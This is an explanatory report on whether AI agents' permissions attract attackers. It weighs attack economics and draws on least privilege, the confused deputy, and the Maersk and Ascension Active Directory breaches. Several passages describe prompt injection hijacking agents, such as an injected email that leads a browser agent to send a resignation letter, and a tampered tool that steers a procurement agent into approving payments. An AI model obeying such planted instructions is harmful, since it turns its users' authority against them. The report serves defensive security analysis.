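# Do the permissions that make AI agents useful also make them targets?

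## What does an attacker want from an AI agent?

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model pursues a goal by choosing actions and carrying them out through software tools. A chatbot can suggest a flight, but an agent can also open the airline's website, pay for the ticket and put the trip in its user's calendar. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, sells agents called dots, which can schedule meetings, make travel arrangements and debug computer systems, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes each dot as always on, with its own computer, working across whatever apps its user connects.

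If an agent can pay for a ticket, anyone who gains control of it can spend money too. The permissions an agent needs for its work may therefore be what attracts attackers. Other systems have held broad permissions for much longer. Examples include service accounts, which software rather than people use to run services or reach other systems; domain controllers, the servers that check identities and permissions for a whole Windows network; and continuous integration (CI) runners, the machines that automatically build, test and often publish software. Agents differ from these systems because they read material from outside and decide what to do next partly based on it.

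### How an agent works

The term "AI agent" has no settled definition, as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, acknowledges in its overview, *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026). NIST, the US standards agency, gives a workable description in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026): at least one generative AI model, plus "scaffolding software" that equips the model with tools.

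The model takes in text and produces text. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the month's invoices. The scaffolding passes the request to the model with a list of available tools, perhaps a mail search, a file store and a payments system. The model replies with the name of a tool and an action for it to perform. The scaffolding runs the tool, adds the result to the model's input, and prompts the model for the next step. *SoK*, a survey by Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), describes this as a loop of planning, selecting a tool, executing and updating the system's state that repeats until the agent reaches the goal, exhausts its budget or refuses. Many agents also have a memory, which carries notes from one step or session to another.

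A model cannot pay anyone on its own; the agent also needs a credential, which is a password, key or token that proves an identity and unlocks its permissions. Since 2 December 2026, ChatGPT dots have been able to sign in to websites with their users' saved logins. The user approves the sign-in, and the dot stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears it (Xcelcor, *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you*, 2026). During that time the dot has standing privilege, meaning authority it keeps whether or not a task needs it. Standing privilege differs from autonomy, which is how much an agent does without a person approving each step. For example, an agent may hold a key for months and still need approval each time it uses the key.

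The last ingredient is outside content. An agent that answers mail has to read mail, and strangers write some of it.

### Skill and permission

Capability is what a model has the skill to do, whether or not anyone permits it, while authority is what a system's permissions and credentials allow it to do. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model, "with the right tools and access", could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. A copy of Astra connected to nothing would still have this skill but couldn't reach any system to use it on. A far weaker model that sorts a finance department's mail may have permission to release payments.

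Some attackers want an AI agent's capability. One way to get it is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. OpenAI's *Security* page lists a post of 30 September 2026 about disrupting a coordinated distillation campaign. Attackers who distil a model don't need access to anyone's inbox. Developers also sell capability widely, within the limits they place on customers, and a given model is equally skilled for every customer. But authority over a particular company's contracts exists in only a few places, so an attacker who wants it has to target one of them.

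Dehghantanha's survey lists seven things that attackers seek from agents: private data, corrupted behaviour, extra privileges, wasted resources, fraud, a lasting foothold, and a way into the software supply chain. Most of these depend on the agent's permissions. For instance, an agent can leak only what it can read. Fraud depends on them only in part, since the survey's category includes both unauthorised transactions, which require permission to pay, and convincing scam messages, which require only a fluent model. The survey also separates goals that are harmful in themselves from goals that give an attacker more leverage. Extra privileges are of the second kind, so an attacker may target an agent to reach other systems through it, even with no interest in what the agent itself holds.

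Agents also accumulate user prompts, company documents and secret keys in one place. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote with its American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts and published in May 2026, calls this "an attractive target for malicious actors".

### Three routes to an agent's powers

The simplest attack is to steal the agent's credentials, as an attacker might from any other server that stores keys. The Five Eyes agencies warn that theft is easier when organisations leave keys unchanged, share them among several agents or protect them poorly. With the credentials, the thief can act under the agent's identity without going through the model, so any caution the developers trained into the model offers no protection.

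A second attacker steers the agent's decisions instead of stealing its credentials. The usual method is prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in material an AI model reads, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. OpenAI demonstrated this on its own browser agent in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025). The company's automated attacker placed an email containing such instructions in a user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and sent the chief executive a resignation letter instead.

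Xcelcor reports that, according to OpenAI, the model does not see the password when dots sign in through the password manager 1Password. This should make the password harder to steal through the model, but it does much less to stop an attacker from steering the agent, because the attacker can use the session that the agent already has open. The Frontier Model Forum also points out that an attacker who plants false information in an agent's memory can influence its later work, long after the original source is gone.

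The remaining route is to tamper with software that the agent depends on, such as a tool, a plug-in or a code library. An attacker who tampers with a tool can use it to run malicious code, and can also steer the agent by putting instructions in the results that the tool returns to the model. The difference between the routes still matters in practice, because a company that replaces all its keys every night gets some protection against theft but almost none against steering or tampering.

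Criminals' use of their own AI agents is a separate problem. A gang that uses its own agent to search for flaws in a bank's network brings capability to the attack, but its authority comes from whatever it breaks into, and the bank may not have an agent at all. NIST left such misuse out of its request for information. Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) survey the two subjects separately in *LLM agents security duality*, though they argue that progress in each contributes to the other. Some cases will involve both, since a gang's agent may well attack a company's agent. A case falls within this report's question if the victim's agent supplied authority that the attacker lacked.

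Agents can also do damage without an attacker, by pursuing a goal in a way nobody wanted. Narrow permissions limit that damage too, but such damage isn't evidence of what attackers choose to attack.

### Least privilege

The standard remedy for excess authority is the principle of least privilege, one of eight principles for designing secure systems that Saltzer and Schroeder set out in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Under this principle, every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job".

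Their example of divided authority is an airline. A reservation clerk may make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names the clerk can supply. A boarding clerk may also print a flight's full passenger list. The airline might withhold the list from the reservations desk so that a police request for it has to go to the proper level of management.

The main argument for the rule is that it limits the damage from an accident or error. Security engineers now use the term "blast radius" for everything an attacker can reach after compromising one component. Saltzer and Schroeder also argued that having fewer privileged programs means fewer unplanned interactions between them, and fewer programs to examine when somebody misuses a privilege. They did not regard any of the eight principles as absolute. They saw a violation as a sign of potential trouble, and thought designers should either account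 for it or satisfy themselves that it was unimportant.

### The compiler and the billing file

Least privilege concerns how much authority a program has. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a failure that depends instead on whose authority the program is using. Hardy called his account a "nearly true story", with inessential details changed. The events took place in about 1977 at Tymshare, a company whose customers shared time on its computers.

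One of the programs on offer was a compiler, which translates a programmer's code into a form the machine can run. A customer could name a file, and the compiler would write debugging information there. Tymshare's engineers also wanted the compiler to collect statistics on how people used the programming language and save them in a file in its own directory. So they gave it permission to write to any file in that directory, which also held the company's billing records.

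A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the destination for the debugging output. (Hardy does not say whether the customer meant any harm.) The customer had no right to write to that file, but the compiler did. The operating system checked the compiler's licence and let the compiler overwrite the billing records, which were lost.

The mistake is hard to find. The operating system enforced its rules, and the code that wrote the debugging output was correct when it was written. In Hardy's account it "became wrong" later, when the engineers added the licence. Forbidding customers to name files in the compiler's directory would not have helped, since some of them might have had a legitimate reason to do so. The underlying problem was that the compiler held authority from two sources, the customer who ran it and the company that installed it, and could not indicate which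 it was using for a given file. Security engineers took from this story the idea of a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its own authority for someone who lacks it.

Least privilege would have reduced the possible loss without removing the confusion. The compiler needed to write to only one file, but its licence covered a directory. A narrower licence would have saved the billing records. A customer could still have made the compiler overwrite the statistics file by naming it, and Hardy notes that this file needs protection too.

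His cure was to replace file names with unforgeable access tickets, each of which both identifies a file and grants permission to use it. The customer would hand over a ticket for the debugging file, the company would supply one for the statistics file, and the compiler would present whichever belonged to the job. A customer without a ticket for the billing file would have nothing to hand over. (Hardy, like Saltzer and Schroeder, calls these tickets "capabilities", a sense of the word unrelated to a model's skill.)

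This cure is unlikely to work well for agents, because a user's request and a stranger's email reach the model as parts of one stretch of text, and the model has no built-in way to separate instructions from information. For this reason David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. He argues that designers should assume some attacks will succeed and judge the impact by the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the agent's tools. By that rule, a successful attack puts the agent's authority at stake, though how often attacks succeed has to be measured separately.

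### The procurement agent

The Five Eyes agencies combine these elements in a hypothetical case. An organisation deploys an agent to approve purchases and correspond with suppliers. To reduce friction, it gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contract files, and it reviews those permissions only once, at the start. Over time, other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's output without question.

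An attacker then tampers with a tool in the agent's workflow. The organisation had rated the tool low-risk, and it may have been on its own, but its connection to the agent made it valuable. The attacker uses carefully crafted requests to steer the agent, whose excessive privileges allow the attacker to alter contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert. Like Hardy's compiler, the agent uses its own permissions to do something the requester could not do directly.

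This is worse than what happened at Tymshare, where the loss was at least discovered. Every payment goes out under the agent's real identity. The audit logs correctly record that the procurement agent approved it, but contain nothing to show that an outsider wanted it approved. Saltzer and Schroeder doubted how far a system could rely on detecting a breach afterwards, partly because a clever attacker might erase the traces, but the attacker in the procurement case has little to erase.

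The agencies wrote the scenario to illustrate a risk, so it cannot show how often such attacks happen. It does show how decisions about an agent's permissions affect the size of the loss. If the agent had been able to draft payments but not approve them, the attacker would have gained only drafts from the same tampered tool. The agencies advise organisations to keep agents to low-risk work.

### A weak claim and a strong one

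The weak claim is that authority raises an agent's value to attackers. OpenAI says its own browser agent becomes a "higher-value target" as it gets more done for its users. The claim is nearly true by definition, since whoever controls an agent gains its powers, and more powers are worth more as long as somebody wants them. Permission to rearrange a calendar adds little for a thief who is after money.

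An agent's value to attackers doesn't establish that they would choose it over other ways to the same end, because attacks also take effort and money. The manager who oversees a procurement agent, for example, may be able to approve the same payments and may be easier to fool. Saltzer and Schroeder used the term "work factor" for the effort and money needed to defeat a protection, compared with the attacker's resources, and warned that for computer systems it is often very hard to estimate.

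The word "must" adds a stronger claim, that nobody can build a useful agent whose authority is too narrow or too short-lived to be worth attacking. Suppose the organisation in the scenario divided the work so that no single component both read suppliers' mail and released money, and the purchasing still got done. Authority would be as valuable to attackers as before, but the stronger claim would be false.

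## When does authority make a system worth attacking?

For an attacker who wants money, an agent is worth attacking when the likely proceeds exceed the cost of trying. Let p be the chance of success, V the value the attacker reaches by succeeding, and C the cost of the attempt. Then:

expected gain = pV − C

Authority affects the result mainly through V, since an attacker can gain more from an agent that can release larger payments. A weak agent that costs almost nothing to attack may still be a better target than a powerful one if attacks on the powerful agent rarely work or cost too much.

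In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, the Microsoft researcher Herley (2016) used this condition to explain why most people on the internet escape harm even though they neglect basic precautions. Herley counted two billion internet users, who would outnumber even two million criminals by a thousand to one. Attackers therefore have to choose, and most assets survive because nobody targets them. In an older model of security, one defender faces one attacker who tries every method until something works, so the defender has to block every possible attack. There are too few attackers for that model to fit every user.

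Herley includes in C the costs of finding a victim worth attacking, breaking in, and turning access into money. The proceeds have to cover failed attempts as well as successful ones.

### An example with invented figures

Suppose an attacker is considering a calendar agent, a finance agent and an employee with the same access as the finance agent. The figures in the table are invented.

| Target | p | V | C | Expected gain |
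|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar agent | 0.05 | $200 | $50 | −$40 |
| Finance agent | 0.02 | $50,000 | $400 | $600 |
| Finance agent with its reach cut | 0.02 | $15,000 | $400 | −$100 |
| Employee, through phishing | 0.10 | $50,000 | $500 | $4,500 |

The finance agent is harder to hijack than the calendar agent and costs eight times as much to attack, but its authority makes it the only one of the two that is profitable to attack. If the company cuts the finance agent's reach to $15,000, the attacker loses $100 on average, even though the agent is as easy to fool as before.

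The attacker breaks even when the value is C/p, which is $20,000 for the finance agent. Cutting the agent's authority to $25,000 would halve what the company could lose in one attack but still leave the attacker an expected gain of $100. Any cut in authority limits the damage, but only a cut to below the break-even point removes the financial motive.

In this example, phishing (tricking someone with a deceptive message) works one time in ten, and the attacker can expect to make $4,500 from it. The finance agent is therefore worth attacking, but it isn't a prime target, meaning one that offers an attacker more than the other available options.

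This is less reassuring for the company if the attacker can try both targets. An attacker with time for only one attempt will go after the employee, but one with more time may try the agent if that fails, since both attempts have a positive expected gain. Herley cites a textbook rule that an intruder "must be expected to use any available means of penetration". He rejects it as a description of what every internet user faces, but it is reasonable for a company that attackers have already singled out. That company has to protect the $50,000 from attacks through either the employee or the agent.

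### What an attack on an agent costs

Researchers can measure p and part of C in the laboratory. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained a model to resist prompt injection and tested it on 80 tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools. An automated attacker with up to 800 tries per task hijacked the undefended model on 81.3% of the tasks and the defended one on 8.8%. The mean cost of a successful attack also rose, from $5.92 to $34.90.

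Both changes help the defender, but $34.90 is very little to pay for a chance at $50,000. That figure is based on only seven successes, though, and excludes what the attacker spent on tasks where all 800 tries failed. The simulated attacker also had some advantages, such as knowing the user's request in advance. Most importantly, it didn't have to find a victim or launder any money.

Finding a victim can be expensive because an agent's permissions are often invisible from outside. Herley calculates how hard the search becomes when profitable targets are rare. Suppose one target in 10,000 is profitable, and the attacker needs one attack in 20 to land on a profitable target. The attacker must then find an observable feature that is about 500 times as common among profitable targets as among the rest. Without such a feature, attacking the wrong targets can cost more than the right ones bring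 in.

This means that keeping an agent's permissions secret has some value. A company that announces on its website that an agent approves its supplier payments makes it easier for attackers to identify the agent as a target. But secrecy is weak protection against an attacker who already knows the company, such as a former employee.

### Many weak agents

An attacker can avoid the search by attacking everyone. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 1,000 people use the same calendar agent and that an attack on it has the same 5% chance of success each time. The attack costs $3,000 to develop and $1 per attempt. The attacker can expect 50 successes worth $200 each, or $10,000 in total, which is a gain of $6,000 after $4,000 in costs.

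The attack becomes profitable once it covers 334 agents, because the attacker can spread the development cost across them and each contributes an expected $9 after the cost of the attempt. These agents have no more authority than before. Each is still worth only $200 to the attacker, and a separate attack on any one of them at the earlier cost of $50 would still lose money.

Herley calls an attack scalable when its cost grows much more slowly than the number of people attacked. Here, doubling the number of agents to 2,000 raises the cost only from $4,000 to $5,000. Attacking them one at a time would cost $50,000 for 1,000 agents and $100,000 for 2,000.

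Scalable attacks are conspicuous, so they alert defenders and attract rival criminals. They also depend on a very low cost per target, which defenders can try to raise. If each attempt on a calendar agent cost $8 instead of $1, the attacker would lose $1,000 overall.

Attackers who put effort into each victim reach far fewer people, so they have to choose richer ones. In an earlier paper, *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, Herley argued that such attackers need value to be visible and concentrated among a few people. They ignore almost everyone else, because an average victim is not worth the effort.

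AI may weaken this division between careful attacks on the rich and crude attacks on everybody. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) argues that scarce human labour has long kept attackers from tailoring attacks to ordinary victims. An attacker with AI agents can probe thousands of different systems at almost no extra cost, and can profit even if most of the attempts fail. This is a position paper and does not measure criminals' profits, but OpenAI's Astra already has the skill that its argument depends on.

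In the invented example, an attack on a single calendar agent breaks even once its cost falls from $50 to $10. With cheaper labour, attackers would also have to choose between targets less often, so being the second-best target would protect a system less than it does now.

### A rating for less than a cent

Researchers have estimated both the cost of an attack and the value at stake for one group of real agents. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, studied ERC-8004, a protocol that gives AI agents public identities on a blockchain and lets people and other agents rate them. The ratings are meant to help an agent decide whether to do business with a stranger's agent. By 13 May 2026, about 173,000 agents had registered on the three blockchains in the study.

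The researchers found that a single top rating was enough to push the median agent's average past 90 out of 100. On Base, the cheapest of the three blockchains, posting one cost a median of $0.0027. The median payment to agents on Base was $0.70, or 259 times the cost of the rating.

That ratio is a poor guide to the cost of hijacking an agent. The $0.0027 covers only the network fee for posting one rating, not the cost of taking control of the agent, persuading a customer to rely on the false score, or cashing out. A false rating also gives the attacker none of the agent's permissions. It may win business for a dishonest agent or take business from an honest one, but that is a different attack from using an agent's authority against its owner.

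The $0.70 median measures money that agents had already received, which an attacker could not necessarily take. The researchers counted only agents with at least one payment that they could trace to that agent alone, so the median describes agents that earn something, while most registered agents may earn nothing. They also left out payments that they could not trace, so some agents had more at stake than the data show. The study therefore provides part of C and a rough stand-in for V, but no estimate of p for the step from a false rating to stolen money.

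Manipulation appears to be common. Xiong and colleagues flagged 90.6% of reviewers on Base as probably coordinated because their accounts traced back to shared funding sources. The researchers did not establish whether anyone lost money as a result.

Their data also bear on Herley's point about rich victims. Agents in the comparison had received a mean of $16.74, about 24 times the median, so a few must have received far more than the rest. An attacker targeting agents in bulk would gain little from the typical agent, but payments on a public blockchain are visible to anyone who can link a wallet to an agent, so a selective attacker could look up which agents were worth attacking.

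### Turning access into money

An attacker may reach something valuable and still be unable to use or sell it. Herley's main example is the theft of bank passwords. Banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud, so thieves need "money mules", people who receive the stolen money and send it on in a form nobody can reverse. A mule can make one or two transfers before the bank notices. The supply of mules therefore limits thieves more than the supply of passwords does, which may explain why stolen credentials reportedly sold for fractions of a penny per dollar in the account.

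The same obstacle protects some agents. A procurement agent that can pay only approved suppliers may have authority over a lot of money, but a thief who isn't an approved supplier can't easily collect any of it. An agent with the same budget is worth much more to a thief if it can add new suppliers, or send funds over a blockchain with no bank to reverse the transfer.

An attacker who can influence how an agent spends money may still gain little from it. In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena (2026) tested whether false news could mislead AI agents that trade shares. In a simulation using historical prices, false good news led an agent with a $20,000 budget to place about $16,000 of orders in the direction the attacker wanted. But the shares stayed in the owner's account. To profit, the attacker would have to trade ahead of the orders, which takes capital and access to a broker. Wang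 and Saxena give an order-of-magnitude estimate of $10 profit per agent.

The owner's loss was a third, separate amount. Over the two-month simulation, agents that received repeated false good news finished an average of $1,309 ahead of agents left alone, because the market happened to rise. But they had taken risks their owners had not chosen, and the same orders would have lost money in a falling market.

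For a thief, V in this case is closer to $10 than to $16,000, which makes a careful attack on one such agent pointless. But a single false story can reach every agent that reads the same news, at no extra cost per victim, so $10 from each could still add up.

Herley's scepticism about criminal profits has aged less well for ransomware, in which criminals lock up a victim's files and demand payment. He mentioned it only as one possible strategy, but it has since become a large criminal business, partly because attackers don't need to find a buyer. The victim pays to recover the files, so access to them can be worth a lot even when nobody else would pay for it. An agent's permission to delete or encrypt a company's records can be valuable to attackers in the same way.

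### Defenders respond to value too

Companies usually guard a payments system more closely than a lunch menu. If they spend enough on protecting their most powerful agents, an attacker's chance of success (p) may fall and the cost of an attack (C) may rise until greater authority no longer increases the attacker's expected gain.

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, asked how much a firm should spend to protect a given set of information. They multiply three quantities to get the expected loss: the damage from a breach, the probability that someone attempts one, and the probability that an attempt succeeds. Spending on security lowers the probability of success, but each further dollar lowers it by less. The firm should stop when another dollar of security would save less than a dollar of expected loss. They showed that, under two broad classes of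 assumptions about how well security spending works, the best amount never exceeds about 37% of the expected loss.

*Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), a practical guide to the model, uses a hypothetical firm to show how value affects spending. The firm has one database worth $100 million and another worth $20 million, each with a 20% chance of a breach. Under the guide's assumptions, spending $1 million on security for either database halves its chance of a breach. This reduces the expected loss by $10 million for the more valuable database and $2 million for the other. The firm spends $4 million in total on the more valuable database, which lowers its chance of a breach to 4%, and $1 million on the other, which lowers its chance to 10%.

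If an attacker could capture the full value of either database, pV would now be $4 million for the larger and $2 million for the smaller. The larger one is five times as valuable but only twice as attractive, before counting any difference in C. In this example, sensible defence has narrowed the gap in attractiveness, but the larger database is still the more attractive target.

Gordon and Loeb's model leaves out the attacker's response. It holds the probability of an attempt fixed, so attackers are no more likely to target a valuable system than a worthless one. Herley's condition suggests that they should be more likely to target the valuable one. If so, the dollar of security that makes an attack unprofitable could be worth far more than the dollars before it, because it would deter profit-seeking attackers altogether. The model's assumption of steadily diminishing returns would then fail,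 and the 37% limit might fail too. According to the guide, other researchers have found cases outside the model's assumptions where the limit does not hold.

In the model, the possible damage is also fixed, and the firm can only make a breach less likely. The owner of an agent can also reduce the damage by removing permissions, though this makes the agent somewhat less useful. Removing permissions may be the better investment when hijacking is hard to prevent. Gordon and Loeb found that extremely vulnerable information can be too expensive to protect, and that a firm may do better to spend its money protecting moderately vulnerable information.

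Security budgets may also lag behind permissions. Gordon, Loeb and a colleague have applied the model to AI-driven attacks and kept the 37% benchmark, according to the University of Maryland's *Smith Researchers Produce New Framework for Smarter Cybersecurity Budgeting* (2026). They advise firms to keep updating their estimates of losses and attack probabilities as conditions change. Giving a calendar agent access to the payments system raises V immediately, but the security budget may stay the same until the following year. The best targets may therefore be agents whose authority has recently increased without matching protection, even if other agents in the company have more authority.

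A small expected gain for the attacker can still be a large risk for the defender, because V measures what the attacker gets, which can be far less than what the victim loses. A thief who wipes a company's customer records to hide a $500 theft gains $500, but the company may lose its customers.

### Attackers who do not want money

Herley limited his argument to attackers who seek a profit. Spies, saboteurs and activists weigh costs too, but defenders can't use a market price to estimate what success is worth to these attackers. V then has to stand for the most they would spend to get what they want.

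This can reverse the ranking in the invented example. The calendar agent was worth $200 to a thief. Suppose it belongs to a government minister, and a foreign intelligence service would pay $1 million to know whom the minister is meeting. With the same 5% chance of success and the same $50 cost, the service's expected gain is $49,950, far more than a thief could expect from the finance agent.

Attacks aimed at information or publicity may also take less work, since the attacker has often succeeded on gaining access and needs no money mules. Herley describes Mat Honan, a journalist whose attackers spent several hours getting into his Twitter and iTunes accounts and wiped several of his devices. Honan felt lucky that they hadn't gone on to his bank account, but Herley argues that they would probably have struggled to make any money from the attack. It still did great damage, and a defender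 who considered only the resale value of Honan's accounts would have seen little reason to protect them.

Gordon and Loeb did not intend their model for national assets or catastrophic losses, so it doesn't fill this gap. Defenders in those settings have to estimate what an adversary wants, and the money an agent handles may be a poor guide. For example, a ministry that ranked its agents by the size of the payments they can approve would put the minister's calendar agent last, even though an adversary may want the minister's schedule.

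## What happened to domain controllers and service accounts?

Most companies keep one central list of users. If a company with 1,000 employees and 50 servers kept a separate list on each server, it might have 50,000 accounts to maintain, and an administrator would have to remove anyone who resigned from every server in turn. On a Windows network, the central list is usually in Active Directory, Microsoft's system for storing identities and permissions, which runs on servers called domain controllers. An employee signs in once, a domain controller checks the password, and the file server, printers and mail system all rely on that check. Administrators can also use Active Directory to change settings on thousands of computers at once.

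An intruder who takes over a domain controller gets the same conveniences. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Detecting and Mitigating Active Directory Compromises* (2024), written with five agencies from the US, UK, Canada and New Zealand, calls Active Directory a valuable target because of its "pivotal role" in checking identities and permissions. The agencies describe 17 common techniques for attacking it. A successful attacker gains access to every system and user that Active Directory manages, often including cloud services. Some intruders stay for months or years, and removing the most determined can require resetting every user's password or rebuilding the directory.

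Attackers usually start somewhere easier, such as an employee's laptop, and work towards the domain controller. Most of the search effort that Herley described disappears inside a company's network, because any user can look up much of what Active Directory contains. The agencies warn that every user has enough permission to find weaknesses and exploit them, and that attackers sometimes understand a company's permissions better than the company does.

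Microsoft's *How cyberattackers exploit domain controllers using ransomware* (2025) reports that attackers breached a domain controller in more than 78% of human-operated attacks, in which a person steers the intrusion from inside the network. In more than 35% of cases, they spread the ransomware mainly from a domain controller. These percentages cover attacks that Microsoft knew about, and may leave out many intrusions that ended on the first laptop. But they fit a pattern in which attackers get in through a weak point and then choose their next target for its authority.

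Campus Technology's *Reports Highlight Domain Controllers as Prime Ransomware Targets* (2025) describes an attack on a small manufacturer by criminals using Akira ransomware. They obtained a domain administrator's credentials and signed in to the domain controller, where Microsoft's security software detected them.

### Accounts that nobody signs in to

A service account often has more authority than the employees who depend on it. Suppose an engineer installs a program that backs up a company's files every night. The program needs an account that can read all the files, and the quickest way to make it work is to add the account to a group of administrators. Nobody wants to remove permissions afterwards, because that might make a backup fail. Changing the password is also risky, because several other machines may have stored the old one. Nobody signs in with the account, so nobody sees a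 reminder that the password is ten years old. Then the engineer leaves, and the remaining staff don't know what the account is for.

Companies also give people too much access, for a similar reason. After NotPetya, destructive malware that spread around the world in 2017, Hummer (2017) interviewed two identity management specialists for IBM. One said that companies give users more access than their jobs require so that a change in duties doesn't slow down the business.

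*Demystifying Managed Service Accounts* (2025), a TROOPERS conference presentation, describes traditional service accounts as ordinary user accounts with passwords set never to expire. Lepide's *The State of Identity and Data Security 2026* (2026) reports that 90% of the organisations assessed had accounts with this setting, more than 13,800 accounts in all. Some of these accounts may belong to people, and Lepide sells security software and doesn't present its customers as a random sample. Still, the finding suggests that the old practice of leaving passwords unchanged is still common.

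An old password matters more on a service account because of how Active Directory lets users reach services. When an employee's computer needs a database, for example, it asks a domain controller for a ticket to present to the database. The domain controller encrypts the ticket with a key derived from the service account's password. Any user may ask for a ticket, including an intruder who has taken over a junior employee's account. The intruder can then try to guess the password on a separate computer, where the company can't lock the account after too many wrong guesses.

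Security engineers call this Kerberoasting, after Kerberos, the protocol that governs the tickets. It is hard to detect because an intruder's request looks much like anyone else's. If the service account is in a powerful administrator group, guessing its password often gives the attacker control of the whole network.

The defence depends heavily on the length of the password. Suppose an attacker can try 100 billion passwords a second, and the company generates its passwords at random from 70 symbols. The attacker could try every eight-character password in about 1.6 hours, but trying every 14-character password would take about 21 million years. People seldom choose at random, though, so an attacker may guess a long password made of familiar words much sooner.

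### One sign-in at Maersk

The Danish shipping company A.P. Moller-Maersk lost most of its Windows network to NotPetya in June 2017. The malware was designed to make computers unusable, though it displayed a ransom demand. Attackers had tampered with an update to M.E.Doc, a program that companies used to file taxes in Ukraine, and Maersk had the program on a server there because it did business in the country. Maersk was probably not the intended victim. Dark Reading's *Maersk CISO Says NotPeyta Devastated Several Unnamed US firms* cites reports that a state was behind the attack and that its target was the Ukrainian government.

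Adam Banks, then Maersk's technology chief, described at a 2019 conference how NotPetya spread through the company, according to Computer Weekly's *NotPetya offers industry-wide lessons, says Maersk's tech chief*. The day before the malware activated, a domain administrator signed in to a server that was due to move to the cloud, made an inventory of it and signed out. The malware stole the administrator's credentials, which worked across the whole company. Maersk had already patched a well-known Windows flaw that NotPetya exploited, but the patch did not stop it from using valid credentials. Banks said the malware infected 55,000 employee computers and 7,000 servers within seven minutes.

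NotPetya destroyed 49,000 of Maersk's laptops and made all 1,200 of its applications inaccessible. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) adds that 17 port terminals had trouble with their cranes and gates. Even so, Banks said 95% of containers reached their destinations on time, because port authorities let Maersk move goods for four weeks and file the customs paperwork later.

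Domain controllers keep copies of the same directory, so a company can normally lose one without much trouble. At Maersk the copies were all online, and the malware destroyed nearly all of them. The Cipher Brief's *Ruminations on the most devastating cyber attack in history* reports that 150 domain controllers were corrupted. Maersk's staff thought they had nothing left to restart the network from, until they learned that a power cut had taken one domain controller offline before the malware reached it. The Cipher Brief places it in Ghana, but Banks and Andrew Powell, who became Maersk's security chief a year after the attack, said it was in Lagos, Nigeria.

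The company flew the surviving copy out and used it to rebuild the directory. Recovering Active Directory took nine days, according to Powell. Powell thought companies should aim for 24 hours because they can't repair anything else until Active Directory is restored. Banks estimated that the surviving copy had shortened the recovery by up to four weeks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025* (2025).

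The cost of the attack to Maersk is uncertain. Maersk put the loss at $250 million to $300 million in its annual report, according to FreshPlaza's *Maersk experiences increasing turnover on growing container market*. In 2019, Banks put the cost at $350 million, of which Idaho National Laboratory attributes $30 million to recovery. In 2025, he put the attack and the recovery at $700 million, not counting lost revenue, a figure that is hard to reconcile with the earlier ones.

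The Maersk case is strong evidence that a powerful credential can spread damage widely, but weak evidence about how attackers choose targets. Nobody seems to have targeted Maersk's domain administrator. The malware happened to be on a server where somebody had recently used a powerful credential, which gave it enough access to turn an infection in one office into a worldwide shutdown. Excessive permissions can therefore harm an organisation even if no attacker has deliberately targeted it.

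### Ascension and the dispute over defaults

The attackers who breached Ascension, one of the largest non-profit hospital systems in the United States, did seek out authority. US senator Ron Wyden, whose staff spoke to Ascension, described the attack in a letter asking the Federal Trade Commission to investigate Microsoft (Wyden, 2025). In February 2024, he wrote, a contractor using an Ascension laptop clicked on a malicious link in search results. The attackers moved from that laptop through the network and used Kerberoasting to gain administrative control in Active Directory. They then sent ransomware to thousands of computers and stole the data of 5.6 million patients.

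The attack shut down computers at many of Ascension's hospitals and led them to suspend surgeries, according to Bloomberg Government's *Wyden Says Microsoft Flaws Led to Hack of US Hospital System* (2025). The criminals used the contractor's laptop mainly to get into the network, and they needed the directory's authority to reach thousands of other machines.

Wyden blamed Microsoft's default settings. Windows still accepted RC4, an encryption method from the 1980s that makes passwords easier to guess from Kerberos tickets, although a much stronger method was available. Microsoft advised passwords of at least 14 characters but didn't require them, even for privileged accounts. Customers could change the settings, but Wyden argued that most never do. His staff asked the company in July 2024 to warn its customers. Microsoft published a technical blog post that October and promised an update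 to disable RC4, but hadn't released the update eleven months later.

Wyden's account relies on information from Ascension, which had an interest in blaming others. Ascension could have set longer passwords or turned off RC4 on its own network. But the risk was well known. *Microsoft Is Finally Killing RC4* (Schneier, 2025) dates knowledge of this form of attack to 2014, and ITPro's *US senator calls for Microsoft FTC probe over gross cybersecurity negligence* cites a 2023 report of a 583% rise in its use. It seems unreasonable to expect every hospital to find and fix a weak setting that one supplier could change for all of them.

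Microsoft had reason to be cautious, since older equipment may stop working without RC4. It told reporters that new Active Directory domains on Windows Server 2025 would have RC4 off by default from early 2026, according to American Banker's *Wyden demands FTC probe Microsoft for cyber 'negligence'*. Existing networks took longer, and Microsoft's *How to manage Kerberos KDC usage of RC4 for service account ticket* (2026) set out three stages for them. Updates in January 2026 warned administrators about accounts that still depended on RC4. The April updates changed the default but let administrators reverse the change for a time, and the July updates removed that option, according to Microsoft's *Enforcement phase for Kerberos RC4 protections begins with the July 2026 Windows* (2026).

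Administrators can still allow RC4 for a particular account if an old device needs it. They can also allow it across a whole domain, but Microsoft describes this as a last resort because it leaves every account vulnerable. The new default helps companies that never looked at the setting, but it doesn't lengthen short passwords or remove service accounts from administrators' groups.

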